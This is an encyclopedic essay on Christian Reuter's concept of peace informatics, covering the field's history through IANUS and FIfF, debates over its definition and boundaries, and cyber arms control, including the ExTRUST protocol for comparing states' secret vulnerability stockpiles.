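# Christian Reuter's concept of peace informatics

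## The peace research and critical computing behind the idea

Peace informatics (in German, *Friedensinformatik*) is Christian Reuter's name for research and teaching that join computer science with peace and conflict research, the study of the causes of war and the conditions of peace. Reuter is a professor of computer science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where he holds the chair of Science and Technology for Peace and Security (PEASEC). He proposes that computer scientists study what their technology does in conflicts and design technology that serves peace.

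Both halves of that proposal predate Reuter's work. Physicists began working on the control of nuclear weapons in the mid-1940s, and West German computer scientists organised against military computing in the 1980s. The two groups had mostly different members and different habits, and Reuter has drawn on one more than the other.

### Scientists and the bomb

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a statement in London that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Russell, Einstein and nine others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs could end the human race, and they called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. In July 1957, twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War did so at the first Pugwash conference, in the Canadian village of Pugwash.

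In April 1957, eighteen West German nuclear scientists published the Göttingen declaration. The government was considering tactical nuclear weapons for its new army, and the eighteen announced that none of them would help to make, test or use such weapons. One of them, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, later led a working group in Hamburg that investigated what a nuclear war would do to West Germany. Unlike signing the declaration, this research required physics. It is an early German case of technical peace research, meaning work by scientists and engineers on weapons, disarmament and treaty verification.

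Four ideas from this period recur throughout Reuter's writing. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung distinguished negative peace, the absence of war and other direct violence, from positive peace, which also requires the absence of harm from unjust social conditions. The Korean armistice of 1953 stopped the fighting, which brought negative peace but very little positive peace. Arms control means agreed limits on the development, possession, spread or use of weapons, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Verification means checking that the parties keep such an agreement. Under the 1987 treaty, each side sent inspectors to the other's missile sites. Knowledge or technology is dual-use if it can serve both civilian and military ends, or both helpful and harmful ones. For example, a plant that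 enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for use in a bomb.

In Darmstadt this tradition took the form of IANUS, an interdisciplinary working group that scientists at the university founded in the 1980s. The acronym is also the name of the two-faced Roman god, a reminder that research can do both good and harm. In *IANUS im FiF und darüber hinaus*, Lederer, Nordmann and Reuter describe the founding as close to breaking a taboo, because even at a technical university scientists then held that research should be free of values. The IANUS members kept to the quality standards of natural science and openly dedicated their work to peace.

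Lederer and colleagues concede that scientists can do peace research without endorsing any goal, as the sociologist Max Weber had shown. A physicist can state that a certain reactor design is suitable if the goal is to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That statement is true or false whatever the physicist wants, and it has the same form as advice on the best virus for killing a civilian population. Their answer to Weber is mainly about method. The same nuclear power station can meet the strictest safety standards in Germany and endanger the world in a country wrecked by civil war, so a physicist who ignores politics will misjudge the reactor. They also draw on the "standpoint" theories of the 1980s to argue that scientists do better work when they examine their own assumptions, just as Galileo did better astronomy than Ptolemy because he took into account that he was observing from a moving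 Earth.

The first argument shows that good nuclear research has to include politics, but not that the researcher has to want peace, since a war planner would also need to know which country the reactor is in. Galileo's example supports self-examination rather than commitment. Commitment to peace is therefore a choice about what research is for, and Lederer and colleagues more or less admit this when they write that they simply prefer the picture of the cancer researcher who hopes desperately for a cure.

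IANUS's method was more distinctive than its philosophy. Two long-standing members, Wolfgang Liebert and Jan C. Schmidt, developed what they called prospective technology assessment. Ordinary technology assessment tends to start late, with experts comparing finished options, but Liebert and Schmidt wanted scientists to look for problems while a design could still be changed. Lederer and colleagues give the example of fusion reactors, which assessors commonly assumed would pose almost no weapons risk if they were ever built. IANUS used expertise in physics and political science to identify weak points in the plans then under discussion. Lederer and colleagues also see a related method in "privacy by design", in which software developers ask from the outset what needs protection and how to provide it. Prospective technology assessment is about as close as the old IANUS came to Reuter's later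 interest in designing technology for peace.

By the same account, the group was for a long time conservative in its choice of subjects. The physicists studied warheads and weapons-grade plutonium, and the biologists and chemists studied pathogens and poisons. Lederer and colleagues argue that the arms race has since spread well beyond such weapons. States and others can hoard security holes in operating systems as they once hoarded arms, and an attacker with a computer might interfere with a reactor or an arsenal. Computer science entered the tradition to address these threats, which the earlier subjects did not cover. In a call for new projects, Lederer and colleagues also state that peace is more than the absence of war. This is Galtung's distinction, though they do not name him.

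IANUS did not survive as an independent institution to pursue this. In January 2018 it became part of the university's Forum for Interdisciplinary Research (FiF), which is unrelated to the similarly abbreviated association described below. Lederer and colleagues blame a research culture that counts only publications from funded projects, and also the group's own failure to renew itself. For years, its members had met for two hours every week, which no grant pays for. The university had meanwhile appointed Reuter to a new chair that originated in an IANUS initiative. Reuter co-wrote this history, so it is partly his own account of his academic background, but the institutional link is documented.

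### Computer scientists and the programmed war

Computer scientists took up the subject later and with more anger. In 1983 millions of West Germans protested against the stationing of new nuclear missiles, and President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defence in space. Both the missiles and the planned defence system depended on computers. That summer a group of computer scientists warned of a "programmed nuclear war" that machines might start or carry out. Some computing departments already had peace groups, including one at the Technical University of Berlin that dated from 1981.

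On 2 June 1984 such people founded the Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Societal Responsibility (FIfF) in Bonn. It was modelled on an American association, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, according to Streibl (2009), in *Das Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF) e.V*, a retrospective by a former board member. Two representatives of the American association, Joseph Weizenbaum and Alan Borning, attended the founding meeting. By early 1987 FIfF had 13 regional groups and nearly 650 members, according to Stadler (2022), in *Gründerzeit. Hightech und Alternativen der Wissenschaft in West-Berlin*. It has hardly grown since, with about 700 members according to its undated self-description, *Forum InformatikerInnen f. Frieden & Verantwortung*.

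Hans-Jörg Kreowski, a computer scientist from Bremen who later chaired FIfF, invited everyone who wanted to disrupt or destroy the "unholy" tie between computing and the military. In the first newsletter, in August 1984, he described the association's purpose more soberly, as studying the use of computers in armament and war, criticising it, making it public and showing alternatives. FIfF was also meant to examine how computers destroyed jobs and served as instruments of state control.

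FIfF's founders asked whether computers could ever be reliable and secure enough to fight a war with, as well as raising a moral question. Bernhardt (2011), in *Mahnen und Aufklären*, recalls that colleagues regarded even asking about military influence on computing as fouling one's own nest. In Bernhardt's account, that attitude ended with the Gulf War of 1990–91, when every television channel showed precision-guided munitions at work. In 1994 and 1995, FIfF carried out a systematic study for the German parliament's technology assessment office on information technology in warfare and what it meant for arms control. Bernhardt, a founding member, calls it the first such analysis in German and the only civilian one for over ten years. The claim to be first deserves some caution because it comes from an insider, but the commission shows that FIfF was working on arms control for computers two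 decades before Reuter had a chair.

Stadler reaches a harsher verdict in an account of a circle of Berlin computer scientists who opened a "science shop" in the Kreuzberg district in 1982. They advised people whose workplaces were being computerised and tried to develop more humane systems. Many of them also joined the Berlin peace initiative and the local FIfF group. Stadler argues that the threat of nuclear war then pushed the constructive programme aside, and that the effort for world peace wore itself out, almost inevitably, in "destructive criticism". However, Stadler's subject is the shop, and FIfF appears only near the end of the story. The study for parliament on how to assess military research also counts against this verdict, because it was fairly useful criticism. But FIfF lacked a laboratory, with staff who could spend years building and testing the alternatives it wanted to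 show.

### From cyberwar to cyberpeace

Around 2013, FIfF started a campaign called cyberpeace against mass surveillance by intelligence services and the preparations of many states for attacks through computer networks. FIfF drew up fourteen political demands, including a purely defensive security policy, a Geneva Convention for cyberspace, no conventional military response to cyber attacks and a duty to disclose security vulnerabilities. FIfF's *Cyberpeace-Appell* (2015) asked the German government and parliament to forgo an offensive cyber strategy, to pledge neither to develop nor to use cyberweapons, and to seek a worldwide ban on them, which is still one of the campaign's demands. After five years, Kreowski judged the campaign fairly successful in its events, publications and visibility, but still far from its real goal.

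FIfF (2026) defined cyberpeace in two senses for a session at its conference on 30 October 2026. In the narrow sense, it is the opposite of cyberwar, which for FIfF includes espionage, sabotage, propaganda, disinformation, destabilisation and terror by digital means and, most recently, with artificial intelligence. In the wider sense, it also covers the path to peace in an increasingly digital world. In the accompanying slogan, FIfF calls for no cyberwar, no digitalisation of war and, finally, no war at all.

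Kreowski gave the reason for the wider sense in a discussion that FIfF (2026) printed in March. Computing now contributes to nearly all weapons, and armies increasingly combine cyber operations with drones and other arms. Many in the campaign therefore see little point in opposing network attacks alone. Kreowski left open whether the campaign should also take on climate change and the exploitation of nature. In Galtung's terms, the narrow definition describes a negative peace for computer networks, while the wider one, with its demand for a world worth living in for everyone, aims at positive peace. That wider goal cannot be verified, whereas a treaty could conceivably ban a class of malicious software, and inspectors could at least argue about how to check it.

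### Does peace informatics descend from FIfF?

In a 2020 article, Reuter traces the field through the physicists' tradition of Pugwash and IANUS, not through FIfF, although his proposal resembles FIfF's 1984 aims closely enough that it might seem to have grown out of them. The history of IANUS is consistent with his account. Lederer and colleagues list the Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental association, a Frankfurt peace research institute and a German network of scientists working on disarmament as possible partners for a renewed group, but they do not include FIfF.

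Peace informatics shares people and subjects with FIfF. Bernhardt and Ingo Ruhmann, who wrote about computing and war for FIfF from its early years, also contributed to Reuter's textbook. Peace research and critical computing were already connected before Reuter entered the field. In 2007, Bernhardt and Ruhmann published a textbook of basic knowledge for peace research with the physicist Jürgen Altmann, the microbiologist Kathryn Nixdorff and Dieter Wöhrle. Lederer and colleagues cite a later edition of it as a source on dual use.

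For its fortieth anniversary in 2024, FIfF (2024) invited people and organisations from its history to present their own work in its magazine. PEASEC was one of many that accepted, alongside the Weizenbaum Institute, a data protection association and several civil liberties groups. *Informatik für den Frieden* (Reuter, Franken and colleagues, 2024) mostly describes the chair's own projects and discusses FIfF only in the final paragraph of its two pages. There, Reuter and colleagues credit FIfF with starting important debates and with an "irreplaceable" contribution to science communication where computing meets social and political questions. They also promise that PEASEC will go on actively supporting FIfF's goals. Such praise is usual in anniversary contributions, and they do not claim that their research programme came from FIfF. On this evidence, FIfF is an older ally of peace informatics,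 whose lineage runs through IANUS.

The two also differ in kind, since FIfF is an association whose members act on a shared conviction. It describes its work as advising politicians and the media, publishing a magazine, and organising conferences, lectures and demonstrations. In its anniversary memorandum, *Informatiker:innen für Frieden*, FIfF makes demands that are meant to win signatures and that no experiment could refute. It calls for bans on offensive cyberweapons, lethal drones and autonomous weapons, for a moratorium on artificial intelligence in military systems, and for targeted killing with the support of such systems to count as a war crime.

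A university chair has to publish findings that other researchers can check, including unwelcome ones. Reuter and colleagues say they study empirically how people use technology, then design new systems and evaluate them in the field. Both they and FIfF worry about governments that keep security vulnerabilities secret for use in attacks, but they respond differently. FIfF demands a legal duty to disclose these flaws. The PEASEC researchers built ExTrust, a system that states could use to find out which flaws they both know without revealing the rest. This is a far smaller step, based on the assumption that states will keep stockpiling flaws for now. In line with this difference, FIfF campaigns for a purely peaceful use of technology, while Reuter and colleagues want to make a "more peaceful" use possible.

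Like FIfF, the chair has values, as IANUS's open commitment to peace shows, but the two disagree over what that commitment rules out. In 2024 FIfF co-signed a declaration defending civil clauses, the rules by which some German universities reject military research. Lederer and colleagues, including Reuter, write that the IANUS commitment neither implies nor presupposes pacifism and has nothing to do with a civil clause. They think universities should be able to explore whether military purposes can sometimes serve peaceful goals, a question FIfF already answers in its memorandum.

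## How Reuter defines peace informatics and where it ends

Reuter has given the field several names. In November 2017, the year the university created his chair, he lectured on "Computer science, peace and security". In 2018 he wrote of *Informatik für Frieden und Sicherheit* (computer science for peace and security), and in 2019 and 2020 of "IT peace research". By 2021 he and his colleagues were calling it *Friedensinformatik*. *Zur Schnittmenge von Informatik mit Friedens- und Sicherheitsforschung* (Reuter, Riebe and colleagues, 2022), an article about their teaching, used the word in its subtitle. *Teaching Peace Informatics* (Reuter, Riebe and colleagues, 2024), a textbook chapter, republished the article in English and translated the word as "peace informatics".

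The later name, *Friedensinformatik*, classes the field as a kind of informatics rather than a kind of peace research, as "IT peace research" had. German universities already had several kinds of informatics, such as *Wirtschaftsinformatik* (information systems for business) and medical informatics. Reuter's view of where the field belongs seems to have changed much less than its name. PEASEC's *Beitrag zur Entwicklung der IT-Friedensforschung* (2020) introduced his article *Towards IT Peace Research* (2020) with the question of whether the field was part of computer science, peace and conflict research, or both, and Reuter's answer was both.

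He wrote that article alone, but he wrote the chapter "Peace Informatics" in the 2024 edition of his textbook with Anja-Liisa Gonsior, Thea Riebe and Marc-André Kaufhold (PEASEC, 2024). The chapter covers the vocabulary of peace and war, then the two parent disciplines, then peace informatics itself. For a definition of the field, however, PEASEC's *Definition und ausgewählte Publikationen* still refers readers to the 2020 article and the textbook's first edition.

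### The definition of 2020

In 2020, Reuter defined peace informatics as a theoretical, empirical and technical field that belongs to both peace and conflict research and computer science. As a social science, it aims to understand the role of information technology in peace and security, and as engineering, it aims to design technology that helps prevent war and escalation. The field includes managing crises and disasters as well as conflicts.

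Much of the theoretical work concerns concepts. Two governments cannot renounce cyber weapons until they agree on what a cyber weapon is. In *Outlook*, Reuter, Aal and colleagues (2024) give the need for such agreement as a reason to settle basic definitions. In a 2020 interview with the science journalist Jutta Witte, Reuter said that a cyber weapon was usually a security hole in software or hardware, combined with code to exploit it.

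The empirical part of peace informatics uses the methods of social research. In the interview, Reuter gave the examples of studying how people use social media in conflicts, what dynamics develop there and which narratives manipulate opinion. The technical part builds on the findings. PEASEC had developed TrustyTweet, a browser plug-in that shows users the signs that a post may be fake news. Reuter insisted that a project start from a deficit, which the group analyses before looking for a technical remedy.

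The engineering aim is much harder to test than the social-science one. Researchers can measure whether people who use TrustyTweet spot more false posts, but they can hardly measure whether it prevented an escalation, because they would need to know how the conflict would have gone without the plug-in. The aim is therefore more useful for choosing projects than for judging whether they succeeded.

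PEASEC also defines peace informatics in one sentence, as dealing with the role of findings and developments from computer science in war and peace, armament and disarmament. This definition is handier, but it leaves out design and disasters. It also states no preference for peace over war, so it would cover a study of how to arm more efficiently as well as a study of how to disarm.

### Membership in two disciplines

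One can reconstruct the case for double membership from three premises:

1. Research belongs to peace and conflict research if peace is either its aim or its object of study.
2. Research belongs to computer science if it uses or develops the methods of computing.
3. Peace informatics meets both conditions.

The premise about computer science is too broad, because astronomers and economists write programs without becoming computer scientists. A better condition would require the work to contribute something new to computer science, such as a protocol or knowledge about how people use a system. Reuter seems to hold his group to a similar standard. In the interview, he said that its members had to be accepted in their own disciplines, so that specialists there could build on their results, and that this usually took extra effort.

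Peace informatics as a whole seems to meet the stricter test of needing both disciplines, but many single studies do not. Of the first seven works that PEASEC lists as selected publications in the field, five are studies of documents, interviews or statistics, one is the textbook, and only ExTRUST is a new system. In one of the five, Schmid, Lambach, Diehl and Reuter analysed Chinese, American and European Union government documents on artificial intelligence. They argued that "arms race" misdescribes the competition and proposed "geopolitical innovation race" instead. The study appeared in the journal *Geopolitics*, and political scientists could have written it on their own. ExTRUST required both cryptography and an understanding of why states keep security flaws secret. These seven works are a small sample, and PEASEC selected them itself.

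### Peace as aim or as object

Reuter's premise about peace research is more problematic because its "either/or" includes both sides of a long disagreement among peace researchers about whether they do research *for* peace or research *on* peace. On the first view, a peace researcher should want peace as a doctor wants health, and should choose questions accordingly. On the second, peace and war are subjects like any others, and a researcher who badly wants one outcome may see it in the data even when it isn't there.

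The definition also includes people whom neither camp would welcome. A defence ministry might hire computer scientists to find out which false stories spread fastest among an enemy's population, so that its own propaganda works better. They would be studying an international conflict with methods from computer science, so nothing in the three premises excludes them. Requiring the object of study to be peace in the narrow sense would not help, because that would also exclude most peace and conflict research, which is largely about the causes and conduct of wars.

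Dropping the "either/or" and requiring every study to aim at peace would exclude too much. A neutral account of how armies use malicious software could be what treaty drafters need, even if its author had no view on the treaty.

The definition works better if the two conditions apply at different levels. The field as a whole aims at peace, as Reuter's engineering aim implies, while a single study within it may simply describe some part of a conflict. The ministry's project then falls outside the field because it serves a different programme. This is close to the position of IANUS, which combines ordinary scientific standards with an open commitment to peace. The drawback is that whether a project belongs to the field then depends on its purpose, which outsiders cannot tell from the work itself. PEASEC and the ministry might collect the same posts and run the same analysis on them. Once PEASEC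 publishes, the ministry can also use its results, so a declared aim gives little protection against misuse.

### Cyber security, technical peace research and PeaceTech

Cyber security is the closest neighbour within computer science, and the two fields often share goals. If a researcher finds a flaw in a widely used operating system and reports it to the manufacturer, everybody's computers become safer, including those of rival states. But a security officer who works for one of those states can succeed by protecting that state's machines and leaving the rival's open. Peace informatics has to consider both sides, because an advantage for one may lead the other to arm. The summary of the 2017 lecture in TU Darmstadt's *Reuter, Christian* already notes that peace and security seem at first to depend on each other but can easily conflict. In the 2024 textbook, Reuter and colleagues describe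 their contribution as bringing concepts such as structural violence (harm from unjust social conditions) and negative peace into debates about cyber security.

Peace informatics is much harder to distinguish from technical peace research. In a 2020 article, Reuter, Jürgen Altmann, Malte Göttsche and Mirko Himmel defined technical peace research in almost the same words as PEASEC's one-sentence definition of peace informatics, but added physics, chemistry and biology to computer science. By that definition, peace informatics is the computing branch of technical peace research, and PEASEC groups the two as a single theme.

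In the textbook's chapter on technical peace research, Altmann sets tasks for computing that mostly concern armed forces: following military developments, analysing their dangers and working out limits that inspectors could verify. Reuter's 2020 definition of IT peace research is broader because it also covers what ordinary people do with technology in a conflict. It would include, for example, a study of rumours in a messenger group.

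PeaceTech, or digital peacebuilding, is the use of technology to help make or keep peace. The GovLab's *PeaceTech Topic Map* describes it as an "emerging yet confusing" field that includes both tools made for peace work and tools borrowed from elsewhere. The book *PeaceTech* contains a twelve-step manifesto for using digital tools in peace processes. Lisa Schirch's chapter on PeaceTech in Reuter's textbook covers crisis maps, early warning of violence, online dialogue and the documentation of human rights abuses.

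PeaceTech usually starts from a peacebuilder who needs a tool. Peace informatics also deals with weapons and with the many technologies that make conflicts worse. ICT4Peace (2022) judged from several case studies that the risks of the digital space probably outweigh its current contributions to peace. Reuter gave PeaceTech a chapter in his textbook, so he evidently regards it as part of peace informatics, though people in PeaceTech may not see it that way.

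The English name was in use before Reuter adopted it. In 2013 Ulrich Mans co-founded a Peace Informatics Lab in The Hague (Leiden University, *Big Data in development and humanitarian aid*, 2015). The lab combined data science, political science and design thinking, and Mans wanted to find out what big data could do for United Nations bodies, the International Criminal Court or a charity dealing with poverty in Mali. In a self-description reprinted by Landl (2017) in *Peace Informatics Lab*, the lab promises data-driven methods to support peace processes worldwide, an aim closer to PeaceTech than to arms control. It is unclear whether Reuter took the English name from Leiden, since it may simply be a translation of *Friedensinformatik*.

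In October 2015 Leiden and the United Nations initiative Global Pulse held an expert meeting in The Hague, where Mans spoke. The applications on the agenda included mobile phone data to fight Ebola and satellite images of earthquake damage. It is debatable whether responding to an earthquake has anything to do with peace, since there are no opposing sides.

### Crisis response as the hard case

Crisis informatics is the study of how people and authorities use information technology in emergencies and conflicts. Researchers in the field look for the benefits of the technology and for measures against its abuse, according to TU Darmstadt's *PEASEC published Special Issue on "Social Media in Conflicts and Crises"* (2019). Since Reuter's 2020 definition includes managing crises and disasters, one would expect crisis informatics to be a part of peace informatics. PEASEC's own list of themes has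 them side by side. In a lecture of November 2024, Reuter (2024), in *Cyber War und Cyber Peace*, gave the list as follows:

- peace informatics and technical peace research, which covers cyber war, cyber peace, arms control and dual use;
- crisis informatics and information warfare, which covers social media in conflicts and crises, the manipulation of opinion and fake news;
- usable security and privacy, which covers resilient digital infrastructure and protective measures.

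The list has changed over time. In August 2020 PEASEC put information warfare directly after the heading "Information Technology for Peace and Security", apparently as part of it, but by 2024 PEASEC had grouped it with crisis informatics. The move makes more sense as a way to divide up a team of more than thirty people than as a statement about what peace informatics is, since information warfare is plainly a form of conflict. It would put those who study social media in one group and those who study weapons in another.

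PEASEC also does not always keep to the division. Its page about the war in Ukraine opens with the definition of peace informatics. There, PEASEC asks what researchers can contribute to a peaceful cyberspace and suggests crisis early warning systems, emergency communication and arms control, without separating them.

A useful boundary for peace informatics is whether the problem involves a conflict between people, and PEASEC's studies show that this works well. Including disasters would require appealing to positive peace in Galtung's sense. Floods kill more people where the poor live in badly built houses, so better warnings might count as work for peace. But by the same reasoning, so would most of medical informatics, and the term would become too broad to be useful.

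**Misinformation on TikTok.** Katrin Hartwig, Tom Biselli, Franziska Schneider and Reuter (2024) showed adolescents TikTok videos, including deepfakes, satire and true news, and then an application that displays indicators of misinformation. Reuter reported in the lecture that, without help, the adolescents were very good at spotting edited videos, for instance by an extra finger, but hardly noticed when emotional music, facial expressions or speech manipulated them. They understood the indicators and responded well to them, mainly because the application gave reasons and not just a verdict. The findings cover what the adolescents noticed and liked. Discussing the textbook chapter on such countermeasures, Reuter and colleagues concede that researchers still have to examine more systematically what the measures contribute to peace.

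The link with conflict is equally loose. Reuter opened the lecture with three examples of disinformation: a false report that moved a share index, deadly advice about bleach during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a video of living environmental activists in Austria, circulated in a false context during a war. Only the video concerns a war. An indicator of manipulative music works the same way on all three, so it belongs to crisis informatics and becomes peace informatics when someone applies it to propaganda or incitement.

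The same goes for a related study that PEASEC lists on its Ukraine page. Hartwig, Ruslan Sandler and Reuter (2024) proposed 35 features of voice messages that might help listeners judge their credibility, and wrote a program to extract them. They asked 20 laypeople to think aloud while assessing messages. The participants found indicators most valuable when these related directly to the content or its creator. Twenty people are enough to find out which indicators confuse users, but not to estimate how much the indicators would improve users' judgement.

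Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) help authorities, companies and citizens deal with security incidents. In a long-running study with the teams of German federal states, Kaufhold, Riebe, Markus Bayer and Reuter (2024) found that staff spent several hours a day watching for news of threats and still had more information than they could handle. The researchers built a dashboard that gathers reports from social media, databases and manufacturers' websites in real time. It uses artificial intelligence to estimate how relevant each report is to a particular team, based on which systems the team looks after and how critical they are. In the lecture, Reuter said how many hours monitoring takes but not how many the dashboard saves.

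The proposed boundary is hard to apply to attacks on computers, because the team responding to one may not know whether it comes from criminals, spies or a hostile state. Reuter said in the 2020 interview that one often cannot tell crime from espionage or from an attempt to provoke a conflict between states. The team has to respond anyway, and if a foreign army turns out months later to have been behind the attack, the team will have used the same dashboard in an international conflict. It is therefore reasonable to keep crisis response and peace informatics close together for such attacks, and this argument is better than the one from floods.

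Reuter and colleagues' study of volunteers in the COVID-19 pandemic belongs only to crisis informatics. It found that volunteers organised practical help through Facebook and Reddit and also supported one another emotionally. The same group compared how exposed states are to failures of undersea data cables, which happen about 150 times a year. This exposure could matter a great deal in a war, although cables can also break without an attack. A follow-up by Jonas Franken, Thomas Reinhold, Timon Dörnfeld and Reuter (2025), which used 4,916 country-years of data, found that state fragility and conflict were among the factors associated with how many cable connections a country has. PEASEC lists this follow-up under peace informatics, although its list places "resilient digital infrastructure" under another theme.

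A study by Laura Guntrum and Reuter (2025) fits the field best, though it doesn't concern armies or arms control. It draws on 92 interviews in seven countries, including Colombia, Nicaragua, Cameroon and Myanmar, with activists who faced digital surveillance and other violence through technology. The activists commonly avoided sharing their location in real time, but most paid limited attention to security software because they were used to popular applications and found them easier to use. Guntrum and Reuter also found that using a virtual private network, which hides a user's internet traffic, can put activists at risk where the authorities treat it as a crime, a danger that a designer who knew only the technology would probably overlook.

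## Cyber conflict, arms control and dual use

Reuter's 2020 article *Towards IT Peace Research* sets out seven challenges for the field. Three arise because states often don't know who is acting: they know little about one another's cyber forces, many kinds of actor can attack, and it is difficult to find out who carried out an attack and convince others of the finding (attribution). Three more make it hard to limit weapons: verification, proliferation (the spread of weapons to new owners) and law. The seventh is dual use. Nuclear weapons also raised most of these problems, but software makes nearly all of them worse.

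### Not knowing who acts

In the 2020 interview, Reuter and colleagues contrasted rocket launches, which satellite images show, with the December 2017 hack of the German government. Almost three years later, nobody had been able to trace the hack with technical certainty.

Attribution has improved since. In the outlook to the 2024 textbook, Reuter and colleagues report that investigators used to rely mainly on analysing malicious software and the attackers' habits, but now make more use of intelligence, including conventional spying. Intelligence helps a government find out who attacked it, but is much less useful for convincing others, because the government would have to reveal its sources and attackers can still lay false trails.

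The variety of actors adds to the confusion. Darknets, parts of the internet that hide users' identities, have markets for hacking services and exploits (programs or methods that take advantage of a software flaw). States can therefore buy from criminals, who can also use exploits that states have lost. States cannot count one another's exploits as they count tanks, so a government will tend to assume the worst about its rival and arm itself, which gives the rival a reason to do the same.

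### Rid's objection

The political scientist Thomas Rid denied that any of this amounts to war. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, a 2012 article and later a book, he took three conditions for an act of war from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz: it must be at least potentially violent, serve as a means to an end, and have a political purpose. Rid found no cyber attack that met all three, and classed the attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion. Stuxnet, a malicious program that wrecked centrifuges in an Iranian enrichment plant, was sabotage. Rid thought such attacks might reduce violence, since damaging a plant with software is less bloody than bombing it.

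Reuter can accept most of this. In the interview, he and his colleagues also say that espionage would not be a cause for war. They worry instead about a "dangerous normalisation" of constant harmful activity, which erodes trust between states. A peace researcher who takes Galtung's positive peace seriously has reason to study that activity whether or not anyone calls it war.

Rid's objection still matters for how cyberattacks are described, because a government that calls an intrusion "war" may feel entitled to respond with military force. His argument is strongest for cyberattacks that are not part of a wider military conflict. In February 2022, however, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, and that attack was plainly part of a war. Reuter and colleagues expect such operations to become a normal part of military conflicts.

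### Why code resists nuclear-style controls

Disarmament is harder to verify for exploits than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large plants to produce, and inspectors can count the centrifuges and weigh the material. An exploit is mostly knowledge, which its owner can easily copy and carry on a memory stick, so a state that promises to delete one cannot prove that it kept no copy.

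Inspection is also a problem because a government whose inspector has seen an exploit can protect its computers against it, whereas a warhead still works after being inspected. States therefore have a strong reason to refuse inspections even if they intend to keep the treaty. Reuter and colleagues point out that there is also no clear line between espionage and attack. The access that lets a spy read a power company's files may let a saboteur switch off the power.

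Proliferation is correspondingly easy. The US National Security Agency had EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows. Somebody leaked it in 2017, and within weeks attackers had used it in the WannaCry malware to disable computers around the world, including those of British hospitals. *ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) cites EternalBlue as an example of how an exploit that one state withholds can threaten everyone, including that state.

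United Nations experts and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) have recommended rules for how states should behave in cyberspace, but these are voluntary. A binding ban would face a problem that the 2024 textbook treats as a prisoner's dilemma: all states would be better off if they all stopped hacking, but each could easily cheat. Without verification, a state that kept the ban would have to trust that its rivals were keeping it too.

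### Measuring the building

One proposal in Reuter's work on verification is to inspect the facilities around cyber weapons. A military computing centre needs electricity, cooling, network bandwidth and staff, and an inspector could measure all of these without reading any files. If a state declares a cyber unit with 200 staff and a two-megawatt power supply, an inspector who finds 600 desks and a six-megawatt supply would have good reason to question the declaration.

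Such measurements can show how big a known facility is and whether it is growing, but they give inspectors very little information about what the computers do. A state could use the same machines to attack another country's foreign ministry, defend its own or forecast the weather. An attack also requires little of what inspectors measure. Ten people can write malicious software on laptops and launch it from undeclared servers that they have rented or hijacked in other countries.

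The power a state's data centres use does not limit how many exploits it can find in the way that the number and type of its centrifuges limit how much uranium it can enrich in a year. A treaty that capped cooling capacity would therefore barely restrict cyber weapons, though regular measurements might reassure neighbours that nothing has changed.

### Confidence-building as a first step

States use confidence- and security-building measures to reduce fear and misunderstanding by telling one another about their forces. In his chapter of the textbook, Jürgen Altmann proposes such measures for cyber forces, modelled on those that European states agreed for their conventional armed forces through the OSCE.

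Not all of these measures work in cyberspace. According to a summary by Reuter and colleagues, states could exchange information about the organisation, personnel, doctrine and budgets of their cyber forces. They could also consult one another and, to some extent, arrange visits. Sharing the characteristics of their cyber weapons or observing large military activities in cyberspace would be too intrusive, or too hard to define and check.

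The measures states have discussed so far are voluntary and deal with civilian networks. Altmann wants binding measures for the military. His proposal is modest, since a government could report its budget truthfully and still use it to buy exploits. But it asks states to disclose only what many already publish about their armies, and it would give them some practice before any attempt to negotiate limits.

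### ExTRUST, a system for comparing secret stockpiles

ExTRUST is PEASEC's most concrete contribution to cyber arms control. It goes beyond confidence-building because it concerns the weapons themselves. Thomas Reinhold, Philipp Kuehn and Reuter designed it with the Darmstadt cryptographers Daniel Günther and Thomas Schneider. States can use it to discover whether they know of the same vulnerability, and can then consider reporting it to the manufacturer.

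Reinhold and colleagues assume that a state knows a flaw it keeps secret also endangers its own computers. They also assume that a flaw is a better candidate for disclosure if another state knows about it too, because an attack that uses it will probably fail or at least have an uncertain effect.

Suppose state A hoards flaws in a mail server, a router and a PDF reader. State B hoards the same flaw in the router and another in a phone camera. Neither wants to show its list. In simplified form, ExTRUST works as follows:

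1. Each state describes its flaws in a standard format. A mathematical function called a hash turns each description into a number, and the same description always gives the same number. A gets 12, 40 and 77, and B gets 40 and 63. (The real numbers are 256 bits long.)
2. B adds a random dummy, say 91, so that both lists have three entries and A cannot tell how many flaws B has.
3. For every entry, each state supplies two random keys, one that means "no match" and one that means "match".
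4. The states' computers jointly sort all six numbers and compare neighbours. They find 40 next to 40 and select the "match" keys for those two entries and the "no match" keys for the rest.
5. The computers shuffle the selected keys and publish them. Only the state that supplied a key knows what it means.

A now knows that B has the router flaw, and B knows the same about A. A has learned nothing about the phone camera. The fourth step uses multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique in which several parties calculate a result from secret inputs that no single computer can read. The protection holds even if all but one of the participants cheat. With three or more states, a participant learns that another state has the same flaw, but not which one.

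Reinhold and colleagues first built a version, later abandoned, on a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can secretly alter. Each state entered its hashes, and any state could look for matches at any time. However, every state held a copy of all the hashes and could test guesses against them unnoticed. A description consists of a platform, a class of weakness and the name of the faulty function, and the researchers estimated that there are about 2<sup>81</sup> possible descriptions. An attacker who has a product's source code has far fewer to test. With 10,000 functions and some 500 classes of weakness, there are only about five million combinations, which an ordinary computer can test very quickly.

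Multi-party computation prevents such offline guessing, but it requires the states to take part in every comparison together. The system therefore fails to meet one of the researchers' requirements, that each state should be able to check at any time without the others' consent. The researchers consider this a weak limitation, but it may matter more politically, since a government can end the arrangement in a crisis by leaving its server switched off.

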